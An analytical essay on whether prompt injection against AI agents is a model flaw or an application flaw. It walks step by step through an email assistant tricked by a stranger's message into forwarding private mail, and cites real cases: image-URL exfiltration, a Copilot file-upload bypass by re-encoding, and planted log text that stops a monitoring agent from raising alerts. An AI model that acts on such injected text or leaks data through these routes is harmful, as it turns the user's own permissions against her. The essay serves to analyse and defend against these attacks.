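# Whether attacks through agent tools are model vulnerabilities or application vulnerabilities

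## What happens when an agent obeys text it reads through a tool?

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks for a person, such as reading web pages, answering email, editing files and running commands. Much of what it reads comes from strangers. If a stranger writes an instruction into a web page or email and the agent follows it, the agent uses its user's permissions to do something the stranger had no right to do himself. Security specialists call this prompt injection. They have discussed it since 2022 and broadly agree on how it works, but not on where the flaw lies. Some place it in the language model, which followed a stranger's text. Others place it in the application around the model, which gave the model the power to do harm. The answer determines who has to fix the flaw and what counts as a fix.

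### The model, its tools and the harness

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number, and generates one token at a time. The model's context is all the input it has at a given moment. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) uses "prompt" only for the part of the context that holds the user's instructions, though many writers use it for the whole input.

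On its own a model can only emit text, as *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) points out, but tool calling lets it act through other software. The model's context includes descriptions of functions, such as one that fetches new email and one that sends a message. When the model outputs a call in the agreed format, with the tool's name and the details it needs, other software carries out the call, using passwords and keys that it holds. The result is added to the context and the model continues, perhaps with another call. Simon Willison, an independent software developer whose weblog gave this subject much of its vocabulary, defines an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025).

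*SkVM* (2026) describes the harness as the software between the model and the operating environment. The harness maintains the connection to the model, registers the available tools, dispatches the calls and controls how much of the conversation stays in the context. It also applies whatever permissions the user has granted. Unlike the model, a harness is ordinary code, so if one of its rules forbids sending mail without approval, the rule applies whatever the model outputs.

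The harness usually puts a good deal of text into the context before the user types anything. This text includes the system prompt, which gives standing instructions for the agent's general behaviour, and descriptions of the agent's tools. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) measured both in two coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code started with about 4,100 tokens of system prompt and 8,700 tokens describing 18 tools. OpenAI's Codex started with about 6,100 tokens of system prompt and 5,300 tokens describing 21 tools. Users can add more tools, including ones written by other companies. The Model Context Protocol, a common format in which services describe the functions they offer, is a standard way to do this.

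### One sequence of tokens

After an agent fetches a web page, its context holds the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the user's request, the model's own call and the page. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) explains that the harness usually appends the tool's output to the conversation as another message and sends the whole conversation back to the model. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this context as a single stream of tokens, divided into parts by special markers called role tags. A tag indicates whose text follows and how much authority it carries. The system prompt has more authority than the user, and the model should use tool output as information but never follow instructions in it.

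Model developers train models to respect that ranking, but nothing enforces it in the way that an operating system keeps one user out of another's files. In *Prompt injection*, a running collection of his posts, Willison (2025) traced the difficulty to the form of the input, which ends up as a list of integers in which any difference between instructions and other text has been lost. This slightly overstates the problem, because the tags are tokens too and training can make them influence the model's predictions, though that influence doesn't guarantee that the model will respect the ranking.

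SQL injection is a similar problem in databases, and it has a solution. The attack works when a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, so that any fragment of a command in the text gets executed. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the text to the database separately, so that the engine cannot interpret the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that nobody can do the same for current language models, because all they do with any input is predict the next token. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), the post that proposed the name, Willison had wanted a similar fix, with one parameter for the instructions and others for the data. In April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible,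 on the architecture of current models.

An agent can obey text it retrieves even when there is no attacker. In 2024 Willison described a chatbot that a developer had built on the documentation for one of Willison's programs. When someone asked it the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil, because its search step had retrieved release notes containing a sample prompt that told a model to pretend to be one.

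### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted party that a model treats as instructions. If the model ignores the text, the injection was only attempted.

In direct injection, the untrusted party is the user. An application combines its own instruction, such as "translate the following into French", with the user's input, and the user enters a different instruction. In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2023) got a model with this kind of translation prompt to answer in pirate English. He did not think that mattered much, since only the person who had asked for the output saw it.

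Indirect injection reaches the model through content that the agent reads. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for*, observing that people had until then assumed the attacker was the user. They showed that an outsider with no access to the system could place text where a model was likely to retrieve it, and demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page open in the user's browser. They also pointed to assistants that read and send email, which an attacker can target without waiting for anyone to visit a page. Swaney (2024) reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also distinguishes direct from indirect injection.

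Jailbreaking is an attempt, usually by a user who wants an answer the model would otherwise refuse, to get past the safety restrictions a developer has trained into a model. Willison (2024) insisted on distinguishing it from prompt injection, which he said requires an application to have joined trusted and untrusted text. A jailbreaker tricks a model into helping the jailbreaker, whereas in an indirect injection the user is the victim and has done nothing unusual.

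Not everyone separates jailbreaking from prompt injection this way. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, according to Pillar Security's *the terminology problem causing security teams real risks*. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as injection only when the user's text imitates a source with more authority, such as the system prompt. Willison himself concedes that the two overlap a good deal. Some applications put their safety rules in the system prompt, where injected text can override them, and jailbreaking techniques can defeat filters meant to stop injection. The dispute over whether the vulnerability lies in the model or the application is mainly about indirect injection.

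### A message in the inbox

The usual example is an email assistant. Willison drew it in 2023 from a prototype by the developer Justin Alvey that listened to spoken requests, searched Alvey's mail and sent replies. Willison asked what the assistant would do with an incoming email containing instructions to forward the most interesting messages to an outside address. In *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, Willison (2026) noted a real case in which a stranger's email caused a commercial assistant to pass the contents of dozens of private messages to an attacker.

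Suppose an assistant can read its user's inbox and send email from her account. A stranger sends her a mostly ordinary message, but in one paragraph he asks the assistant to forward her private correspondence to him. She does not open the message, and the next morning she asks the assistant to summarise her new mail.

1. **The content arrives.** The mail server accepts the stranger's message like any other. As Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, remarks, a tool that reads email is an ideal source of untrusted content, because an attacker can simply write to it.
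2. **The model reads it.** In response to the user's request the model emits a call to the reading tool. The harness runs the call and appends the new messages to the context. The stranger's paragraph now sits in the same sequence of tokens as the user's request, under the tag for tool output.
3. **The model proposes a tool call.** If the model treats the paragraph as an instruction, its next output includes a call to the sending tool, with the stranger's address as recipient and the private mail as the body. To say that the model "obeys" means no more than this. It has produced some text and nothing has left the account. Nor is the outcome fixed in advance: models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the same message may fail one day and succeed the next.
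4. **The harness runs the call.** It checks that the tool exists and that the assistant has permission to use it. Both checks pass, because the user did allow the assistant to send mail. A forward that she wanted and a forward that the stranger wanted have exactly the same form. A stricter harness would stop here and show her the draft, a precaution that Willison was already recommending in 2023.
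5. **The data leaves.** The sending tool uses the user's own credentials, so the mail service has a valid request from the account holder and delivers the message. The user receives her summary, possibly with no sign that anything else happened.

No one in this sequence stole a password or broke into a computer. The assistant is what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

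Besides the attacker, five parties affect the outcome. The model developer trains the model. The application builder writes the harness, chooses the tools and sets the default permissions. The toolmaker writes a tool, such as the connector to the mail service. The deployer installs the assistant and connects it to a real mailbox, and the user gives it tasks. One organisation or person often fills several roles. Anthropic and OpenAI both train models and build the agents that run on them, and a person who sets up a mail assistant for herself is both deployer and user.

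| Step | Who has control | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|
| The content arrives | Deployer; application builder | Whether to connect this mailbox at all; whether the agent may read mail from unknown senders |
| The model reads it | Toolmaker; application builder; model developer | How much of each message the tool returns; how the harness labels it; what the role tags are |
| The model proposes a call | Model developer; application builder | How to train the model; which model to use and what the system prompt contains |
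| The harness runs the call | Application builder; deployer; user | Which checks exist and what the defaults are; which permissions to grant; whether to approve this message |
| The data leaves | Toolmaker; deployer | Whether the sending tool accepts any recipient; what rules apply to outgoing mail |

The user has the least control, even though the mail is hers. She can refuse the forward at the fourth step only if the application builder gave her a chance to see it.

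### Weakness, vulnerability, exploit, incident

Computer security distinguishes a *weakness* from a *vulnerability*, and much of the argument depends on the difference. A weakness is a kind of flaw that can occur in many products. Here, the weakness is that a program can use its user's authority to act on instructions in content from strangers. A vulnerability is a flaw in a particular product that an attacker can exploit. For example, the current version of an email assistant might forward mail at a stranger's request without asking anyone. Weaknesses are listed in a public catalogue called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), and vulnerabilities in another called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE).

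An *exploit* is the means of taking advantage of a vulnerability, in this case the stranger's paragraph, if it works. An *incident* is a specific event in which somebody suffers the consequences, such as this user's correspondence going to that address on a particular morning. The four do not always occur together. A researcher who sends such a message to her own test account has an exploit and has shown a vulnerability, but no incident has occurred.

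It is usually easy to name the vulnerable product in ordinary software, but it is hard with the assistant. If the same model runs in a harness that has no sending tool, the stranger's paragraph can still make it emit a call to forward the mail, but no mail leaves. A different model in the original harness may ignore the paragraph and write the summary. Either change can prevent the leak, so a successful change doesn't by itself show which component had the flaw.

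### The two views

On the *model view*, the flaw is in the model, because it treated a stranger's text as an instruction even though the tags in its context marked that text as tool output. The model's developer is then responsible for fixing it, and every application that uses the model stays exposed until the developer does.

On the *application view*, the flaw is in the assistant's design, because its builder let a component they knew to be unreliable send private mail. The builder is responsible for fixing this by removing that power or requiring a check before mail is sent, whichever model the assistant uses.

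## Why call it a flaw in the model?

The best-known argument for the model view starts from the comparison with SQL injection.

### The SQL precedent

The security writer Daniel Miessler (2025) argues in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* that prompt injection should be classified the same way as SQL injection, because both mix commands and data in one channel. He points out that SQL injection has its own entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, CWE-89, and that nobody in security dismisses it as just a route for attacks.

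Miessler was replying to his friend Joseph Thacker, who had argued the day before in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that injection is usually only a means of delivery and that the real bug is what the application lets the model do. Miessler finds this fairly compelling. If someone pumps poisoned water into a garden, the hose isn't the vulnerability. But he thinks the argument leaves out the risk to the system as a whole. His example is the Pope, who has to stand within reach of thousands of strangers to do his job. Anyone planning the Pope's security would still count that as a vulnerability. Miessler compares the application to the Pope, who has goals, and the model to the Pope's body, a component with a limitation that puts those goals at risk.

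Miessler thinks that if planners treat standing in a crowd as a condition of the job, and only poor screening or a lack of bulletproof glass as the vulnerability, they may stop looking for alternatives such as a body double or a hologram. He fears that people who accept language models' confusion of instructions with data as background risk will likewise stop searching for architectures without it, such as ones that use signed instructions or separate the two in hardware.

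So far the label doesn't seem to have had that effect. Microsoft (2025) calls indirect prompt injection "an inherent risk" in a post about its defences that also describes a good deal of research on the problem. One project tries to detect injections from a model's internal activations, and another was a public contest in which more than 800 people attacked a set of defences. But most of this work detects injections or limits the damage they can do, and none of it is the new kind of model that Miessler hopes for, so his worry may be partly right.

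David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to the comparison with SQL injection because language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. He says SQL injection peaked around 2010, and that a decade of breaches then led to better defaults, which have made it rare on websites. He calls the comparison dangerous because people who lived through that may assume prompt injection will end the same way, and he thinks there is a good chance it never will. Miessler concedes the difference in a note, saying the situation with language models is "much worse". He also reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told him that solving prompt injection would take a fundamental advance in computer science.

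The difference also affects who is at fault. CWE-89 places the flaw in the program, typically a website, that builds a database command from outside input without making that input safe, not in the database. The website's developers have to repair it, which is fair because they could have passed the text safely with a parameterised query. Read literally, then, Miessler's precedent supports the application view. But the builder of an email assistant had no such safe channel to use, because the model lacks one, so holding the builder responsible looks much less fair. David C's point therefore supports Miessler's conclusion even though it weakens his analogy.

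David C, by contrast, calls prompt injection a class of application vulnerability, in which developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content and then treat the model's response as if a robust boundary separated the two. On this definition, the developer's mistake is relying on a boundary that doesn't exist.

### Claude refused what Copilot accepted

If one model refuses an input that another obeys, the second model may seem to be at fault. John Russell, a security engineer, made a comparison like this in a dispute with Microsoft over its assistant, Copilot. The security news site BleepingComputer covered the dispute on 6 January 2026, and Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026) summarised that report in Japanese.

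According to TecnetOne, a security company, Russell said he had found four security issues in Copilot. They involved direct and indirect injections that exposed the system prompt, a way around the file upload restrictions, and a way to run commands inside Copilot's isolated Linux environment. The upload bypass drew the most attention. Copilot rejects certain file types, but Russell uploaded a forbidden file by re-encoding it as plain text, and could then reconstruct it within the session.

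Microsoft replied that the reports were out of scope under its published criteria. According to Mynavi News, Microsoft said a report can be out of scope because it crosses no security boundary, affects only the finder's own environment, or yields only low-privilege information. A December 2024 copy of the rules for Microsoft's Copilot bounty programme already listed prompt injection that affects only the attacker among the issues that typically earn no reward. OWASP also holds, according to TecnetOne, that exposing a system prompt is not in itself a vulnerability. The exposure matters if the prompt contains sensitive data or enforces security rules.

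Russell answered that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs. HackingPassion's *Microsoft Patches Copilot Vulnerability That Leaked Data with One Click* (2026), a post on a personal blog, claims that Claude refused all of Russell's methods, but gives no details of the tests. If the tests were fair, they are good evidence against the excuse that every language model must behave as Copilot did.

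Russell's findings are much weaker evidence of a flaw in Copilot's model. He compared two products, each with its own harness and system prompt around the model, and a refusal could come from any of the three. A restriction on uploads is normally a check in ordinary code, and one that checks only the file type will miss the same content in another form. The Linux environment is also part of the harness. Of the issues he reported, only the exposure of the system prompt clearly depends on how the model treated text. Some researchers told BleepingComputer that the whole problem was poor input validation. Russell's own conclusion, as TecnetOne reports it, was also closer to the application view than to the model view, since he placed the fault in the validation and controls of Microsoft's implementation.

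A few refusals also don't show how a model will respond to other wordings. In 2026 the security firm Cato found that Copilot rejected a direct injected instruction but followed a version that looked like a routine business requirement, according to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that a coding assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4 also followed injected text, though not on every attempt. Copilot doesn't always run on the same model. According to HackingPassion, Microsoft enabled Claude models in it by default for most business customers on 7 January 2026, the day after BleepingComputer's report.

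To support the view that the flaw is in the model, a comparison would have to change only the model, keep the harness, tools and permissions fixed, and repeat many attacks in many wordings. If one model then followed the attackers' instructions far less often, the model would account for the difference. That would show that developers can avoid the worse model's behaviour. It wouldn't settle whether to protect a mailbox by using a better model or by removing the tool that sends email.

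### When the harm is a missing alert

Some products may have no tool to remove. Thacker thinks the application is at fault in about 95% of cases, though that figure is an impression, not a count. He describes an exception in which a company uses an agent to read its security logs and raise an alert when something looks like an attack. An intruder gets text into the logs that makes the agent ignore a real threat. Thacker considers this a vulnerability in its own right, because no architectural control can prevent a missed threat. A human could review everything, but the company would then have little reason to use the agent.

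With the email assistant, the harness has a chance to stop the forward. Here the attacker wants the agent to do nothing, so the harness has no tool call to inspect, and a fooled agent produces the same output as one that has correctly found nothing. The builder can't keep out untrusted content either, because the agent's job is to read logs, and logs record what intruders do.

David C gives an example of the same kind, though he uses it to illustrate injection in general. A recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides text in his CV instructing the model to approve him. The harm is a wrong score, and the system is designed to accept the model's scores.

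An application builder could still keep conventional detection software running on the logs and allow the agent to add alerts but never dismiss any. This would fit a rule that David C reports from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An intruder has no authority to dismiss alerts, so an agent reading his text shouldn't have it either. The builder could also have people check a random sample of the logs that the agent did not flag.

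These measures help, but they don't remove the problem. Conventional software only protects against threats it can recognise by itself, and a company presumably buys the agent to catch the others. The model's judgement is the only defence against those, and the attacker's text can change it. Sampling would sometimes reveal the deception, but probably after the attack. Thacker's own remedies are better system prompts, input filters and better model training, after which he would accept the remaining risk. The prompts and the training are meant to change what the model does with the text it reads.

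David C would say that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. This is the application view's last resort, and it always removes the risk, but only by giving up the product. A builder who followed the advice would have concluded, without fixing anything in the agent, that its model wasn't good enough for the job, which is more or less what the model view claims.

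Not every failure of the log agent is prompt injection, though. The planted text might falsely state that the suspicious activity was an authorised test, without giving any order. A human analyst could fall for that too, and a model that never took orders from its logs would still have to decide whether to believe it. A model developer who solved prompt injection would therefore solve only part of the log agent's problem.

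### One repair for every application

A model that reliably ignored strangers' instructions would protect the users of every product that ran on it, including products whose builders had never thought about the problem, while a builder who removes her assistant's ability to send mail protects only her own customers.

The history of one kind of leak shows why people want to treat these attacks as flaws in the model. In 2023 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported to Microsoft that injected text could make Bing Chat leak a user's data through the images it displayed. According to *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* (2026), a post on his blog Embrace The Red, Microsoft was the first to acknowledge and fix the flaw, and the vendors of Claude, Gemini, GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and many other products followed, each with its own fix.

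Others who have found such flaws also suspect a common cause. In 2025 researchers at Aim Security showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot search internal files and pass on what it found, without a click from the victim. They told Fortune (2025) that the cause was a fundamental design flaw in agents that use language models, with implications beyond Copilot. After another security firm, Varonis, found its third major Copilot flaw of 2026, the United Nations University (UNU) wrote that Microsoft had fixed that specific flaw but that models still could not reliably separate content from instructions.

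Yet every vendor on Rehberger's list fixed the problem in the application. They changed what their products would display or load, which is more dependable than training a model to resist injection. A retrained model also doesn't reach every application at once, because developers have to switch to it first.

The reply is that each of these rules blocks only one way of sending data out. By the time Cato examined Copilot in 2026, Microsoft had restricted image loading in the browser. Cato sent the data out through other Microsoft services that the restriction didn't cover, and Microsoft had to patch those as well. As long as the model obeys the attacker's instructions, the attacker can look for another route. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works at Pillar Security, similarly warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) that some controls that worked for human operators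 fail when an agent does the work. In some attacks, lists of approved commands helped the attacker because they already included the commands he needed.

Model developers have accepted only part of this duty. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), a survey of which reports AI companies accept, found prompt injection in scope at 71% and jailbreaking at 27%. The vendors that spell out their scope are typically model providers, so model developers do accept reports of injection. But accepting a report doesn't commit them to repairing the model, since many of these companies also build applications and may fix the problem there.

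Microsoft, which both develops models and builds applications, says it doesn't rely on blocking every injection. It tries to keep successful injections from harming customers by limiting permissions, blocking routes for sending data out and requiring user consent. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved", according to HackingPassion. If that is right, waiting for a single fix from model developers is a poor plan for anyone with an agent in use now. Developers are still responsible for making their models harder to fool.

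### Can an inherent property be a flaw?

If an attacker can get any current model to follow planted text, and nobody knows how to prevent it, one could argue that this is how language models behave and that the flaw is in the application, just as we blame a leaking tank for a fire and not the petrol.

Microsoft makes a more careful version of this objection. People give a model text to influence its output, and that influence is often harmless. Microsoft therefore says that prompt injection is "not necessarily a vulnerability" and counts it as one only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user didn't intend. It compares its approach to the protections that keep memory errors in ordinary software from being exploited.

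The comparison with memory errors partly weakens the objection. Programmers still call a memory error a bug when protections contain it, and they try to remove it too. David C's post mentions an ARM processor feature that tags memory by purpose and enforces the separation, so hardware designers did find a way to add the missing distinction. Miessler hopes for something similar in language models.

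The objection is right that a model has to be open to influence. A summary that took nothing from the email would be useless. Sometimes the user also wants the agent to follow instructions in a document, such as the steps for installing a program, so the model can't ignore every instruction in tool output. But when she asks for a summary of her mail, nobody with authority has asked the model to act on a paragraph that a stranger wrote in one of the emails. A model that obeys that paragraph is departing from the behaviour its developer trained it for. Engineers would normally call that a defect, even if it is common and hard to remove.

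The tendency to obey is better described as a weakness than a vulnerability, though, because a model with no tools, whose output nobody acts on, gives an attacker nothing to exploit. Miessler's precedent fits, since CWE-89 is an entry in a catalogue of weaknesses. The weakness becomes a vulnerability once a product gives the model's output some effect. The email assistant is vulnerable because its sending tool needs no approval, and the log agent simply because the company trusts its verdict.

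Microsoft's severity criteria for AI systems include a category called "Inference Manipulation", for vulnerabilities that let someone manipulate a model's response to individual requests without changing the model. Manipulating a response can therefore count as a vulnerability, even though the Copilot reports didn't qualify.

Miessler accepts a narrower standard for bug bounties. He thinks a bounty report should demonstrate a specific attack and its impact, because bounty programmes exist to address specific, acute issues. He notes that many hunters submit prompt injection without describing how anyone could exploit it, which causes problems for the teams who sort the reports. But he wants the security engineers responsible for the whole product to treat the model's confusion as an active vulnerability, even while there is nothing to patch.

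## Why call it a flaw in the application?

People who call these attacks application vulnerabilities focus on what someone can fix now. Willison said in 2023 that prompt injection isn't an attack on the models themselves, and in 2024 he defined it as a class of attacks on applications built on language models.

A definition can't settle where the flaw is. A burglar who picks a lock attacks the house, and the lock may still be bad. But Willison also argues that the damage depends entirely on what the application can do. An injection that makes a translation service look silly could empty a mailbox if the same model ran an email assistant.

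A defender can also learn little from an attack's wording alone. A sales manager might ask her assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to someone, but the same sentence is an attack if a stranger wrote it. Willison warns that a filter trained on jailbreaks may catch requests for dangerous recipes and let this one through, because nothing in it looks forbidden. The defender needs to know who wrote the sentence and whose mailbox it concerns. The model gets a hint of this from the role tags, while the harness can store it as data and check it with ordinary code.

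### Three bugs in one email assistant

Thacker used to report prompt injection as a vulnerability in its own right. In a November 2025 essay, he explains why he changed his mind, using the example of an application that lets people chat with their email. An attacker sends the user a message, the user asks for a summary, and her private mail leaks. Thacker describes three ways this can happen.

In one attack, the application displays images in the assistant's answers. The injected text makes the model include an image whose web address contains the private summary, and the user's browser sends the summary to the attacker when it tries to load the image. The builder can fix this by making the application ask the user before it loads anything external, or by allowing images only from a few trusted sites.

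In another, the assistant simply emails the summary to the attacker. Thacker's fix is to make the user approve every outgoing message.

If the assistant can also fetch web pages, it can request an address that contains the summary. The safest fix is to remove its access to the web. Thacker ranks user approval next, and mentions an increasingly common rule that lets the assistant fetch only addresses the user has supplied.

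The attacker's message is nearly the same each time, but a builder who fixes how the application handles images hasn't fixed how it handles email or web requests. The builder therefore can't tell what to change from a report that says only "prompt injection". Thacker complains that some companies reject such reports as duplicates, which costs him and his friends money. He asks bug hunters to name the action, for example "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent".

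On the model view, the three bugs have a single cause. Thacker takes the application view because the injection itself may be unavoidable. He uses "root cause" to mean something close to "the cause that somebody can remove", and his 95% estimate depends on that meaning.

Thacker's fixes are also harder to get right than they sound. Willison (2026), in *162 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes three products with similar restrictions, each with a gap. The email assistant Superhuman allowed images only from approved sites, but the list included a Google domain whose forms would store whatever an attacker sent to them. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and images in such a message could leak data when the user opened it. Anthropic's Claude could fetch only addresses that came from the user or its search tool, or links on pages it had already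 fetched. Ayush Paul built a site where Claude could spell out the user's name by its choice of links, and Anthropic then removed the permission to follow such links. All three gaps were in the products' ordinary rules, which supports Thacker's view that the repair belongs in the application.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Security engineers had a name for this kind of failure long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and they could name a file for the compiler's debugging information.

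Tymshare also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler a licence to write files in its own directory. That directory held both the statistics file and the customers' billing file. One user gave the name of the billing file as the place for his debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open that file because the compiler had a licence to write there, and the billing information was lost.

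Hardy argues that the compiler's code was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company added the licence. From then on, the compiler had authority from both its user and its licence, and no way to specify which one to use. Hardy doesn't blame the code for writing output where the user asked, since users had good reasons to name files in other directories. A list of forbidden names would have needed updating whenever someone added a sensitive file.

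The email assistant could have a similar history. Suppose its first version could only summarise mail for its user. Text in a stranger's email could spoil the summary, but it couldn't make the assistant send anything. Then the builder adds a sending tool. The model is unchanged and follows strangers' instructions as often as before, but now those instructions can make the assistant send out private mail. If Hardy is right about the compiler, the builder's mistake was adding the tool.

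Hardy's remedy was to grant permission through capabilities, each of which identifies a particular resource and carries the right to use it. The compiler would have one for the statistics file, and each user would give it another for his own output file. A user with no capability for the billing file could not have the compiler write to it. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) recommends something similar for language models, with narrowly scoped capabilities in place of unrestricted access to tools. If the user asked her assistant to forward an itinerary to her partner, the assistant would get the right to send one message to him and could not send anything to a stranger's address.

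Something still has to decide which capabilities a request needs. In 2025 Willison considered a Google proposal to adjust an agent's permissions to each task. He could only imagine building it with more AI, which injected text might also influence.

Papers disagree about what counts as a "confused deputy", so the name alone doesn't prove that the application is at fault. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies it to cases like the inbox attack, where injected content makes an agent use its legitimate authority for the attacker's goal. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves it for an agent that does for its own user what the user isn't allowed to do, such as showing an employee everyone's salaries. The inbox attack doesn't meet that definition, because the user is allowed to send her own mail. The definition better fits a case from June 2026, when hackers took over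 Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to link a new email address to them. Willison hardly counts that as injection. The application needed to check that the person asking owned the account, whatever model it ran on.

MITRE's *CWE-441*, the weakness catalogue's entry for confused deputies, notes that the idea arguably underlies most vulnerabilities that need an active attacker, including SQL injection. So calling an agent a confused deputy places the fault in the agent, but doesn't settle whether the fault is in its model or its harness.

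The entry's definition is more useful. MITRE describes the weakness as a product passing on a request without preserving where the request came from. An email assistant's harness has the sender of each message, but once the model has read them all and emitted a call, nothing in the call shows whose words prompted it. That information is lost inside the model, so the harness has to either treat the call as the user's wish or assume an attacker prompted it.

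### Assume that the attacker has the tools

David C recommends assuming that prompt injection is worse than an ordinary confused deputy. Programmers can repair the ordinary kind, as Hardy did, but David C argues that an agent's builders can only reduce the risk. To judge how bad an injection could be, he suggests imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. Willison gave similar advice in 2023, telling developers to assume that anyone who can get text into the system can trigger any action available to the model, and to limit the "blast radius" of an attack.

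David C's other rule is that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, so the builder knows what to remove. Both rules are easy to apply to the inbox.

| What the assistant can do | If the stranger could do it directly | Can he do it already? |
|---|---|---|
| Show the user some text | He could mislead her | Yes, by writing to her |
| Read her other mail | He would see everything, including password resets | No |
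| Send mail from her account | He could write to her bank or her colleagues as her | No |
| Load any web address | Nothing by itself, but it would carry out whatever he had read | Yes, but without her data |

No sensible builder would give a stranger the second and third powers. Under the privilege rule, the assistant would lose both the sending tool and access to the rest of her mail as soon as it opened his message. Cutting off the rest of her mail is stricter than necessary if the assistant can only put what it reads into a summary for her. David C's own example is milder, since he says only that a model processing email from random people shouldn't have access to privileged tools.

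The case in the first row can still cause harm, because the user probably trusts her assistant more than she trusts an email from a stranger. In 2023, Willison described how injected text could make an assistant report an error and ask the user to paste a block of code, which secretly contains her data, into a website. Removing the assistant's sending tool doesn't prevent this attack.

A more basic objection is that the worst-case rule ignores how often the worst case happens. It treats a model that follows one injected instruction in ten thousand like a model that follows them all. In 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to try to make his assistant, which ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, leak a secret by emailing it. None of about 6,000 attempts succeeded. Willison took this as a sign that training helps, but he still wouldn't use such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage,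 because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

I think he is right to be cautious about a mailbox, since an attacker can try again with almost no effort and the user can't take back a leaked email. For an assistant that can only add items to a shopping list, the worst case is a wrong list, so the rule gives little reason to worry. The rule is therefore less pessimistic than it sounds. The builder can estimate the possible damage but not the model's reliability, and the rule makes her decision depend much more on the damage.

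### Where a fix could go

NVIDIA also takes the application view, but its argument rests on the purpose of public records of flaws. *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a CVE identifier should help people find and fix a particular flaw. Before giving one to a model, NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, such as the confidentiality of data. It would also ask whether the problem is unique to that model, since otherwise the identifier would tell users only that all models are open to such attacks.

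NVIDIA answers no to both questions in almost all cases. It compares a model under attack to the database in an SQL injection, which works as its designers intended. NVIDIA considers one exception, a model with a backdoor that an attacker planted by poisoning its training data. The backdoor is a defect in a specific set of weights, and a warning about those weights would be useful.

The post discusses jailbreaks, stolen models and leaked training data, but not agents that read a stranger's text. In the inbox example, it is less clear whether the model is working as intended. Somebody who copies a model by sending it millions of queries gets normal answers, but a model that obeys instructions in tool output is doing what its developer trained it not to do. Even so, no confidential data is exposed until the harness sends the mail.

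NVIDIA's answer on uniqueness is convincing for now. If attackers can sometimes steer every current model, an entry saying that they can steer a particular one doesn't help a deployer decide what to do. But if most models resisted a certain attack and one popular model didn't, an identifier for that model would give people a reason to replace it. NVIDIA's argument gets weaker as models come to differ in how well they resist attacks.

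### When the permissions are the product

Builders can often remove a permission without much loss. An assistant that summarises mail doesn't need to load images from anywhere on the web. Other products are useful only because of their permissions. Willison gives the example of an ordinary request to find the latest email with the travel itinerary, pull out the flight number and forward it to a partner. The assistant has to read a message from the airline and then send one from the user's account. The airline has no right to send mail as the user, so under a strict privilege rule the assistant would lose the sending tool before it could forward the flight number.

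Willison accepts the consequence. He said in 2023 that a whole class of applications wasn't safe to build, and that he often told developers to stop. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, is less strict. It says that an unsupervised agent should do at most two of three things in one session: read untrusted input, reach sensitive data or systems, and change things or communicate with the outside. The itinerary example involves all three, so a human would have to approve the message.

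A user who approves a tool call authorizes it herself, which solves the problem of lost origins only if she reads what she approves. A study that Anthropic published in August 2026 replaced one permission request in each tester's coding-agent session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. An email assistant would ask for approval less often, so its users might read each request more carefully.

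OpenAI made the restriction optional. Its Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT limits the outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker, but isn't designed to stop injections from reaching the model. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, said the mode wasn't meant for everyone, because it reduces functionality. Willison inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect users from a determined attacker. If so, OpenAI knows about a safer design and has decided that most users are better off without it. That may be a reasonable decision, but it makes "design flaw" an odd name for the risk that remains in the default settings.

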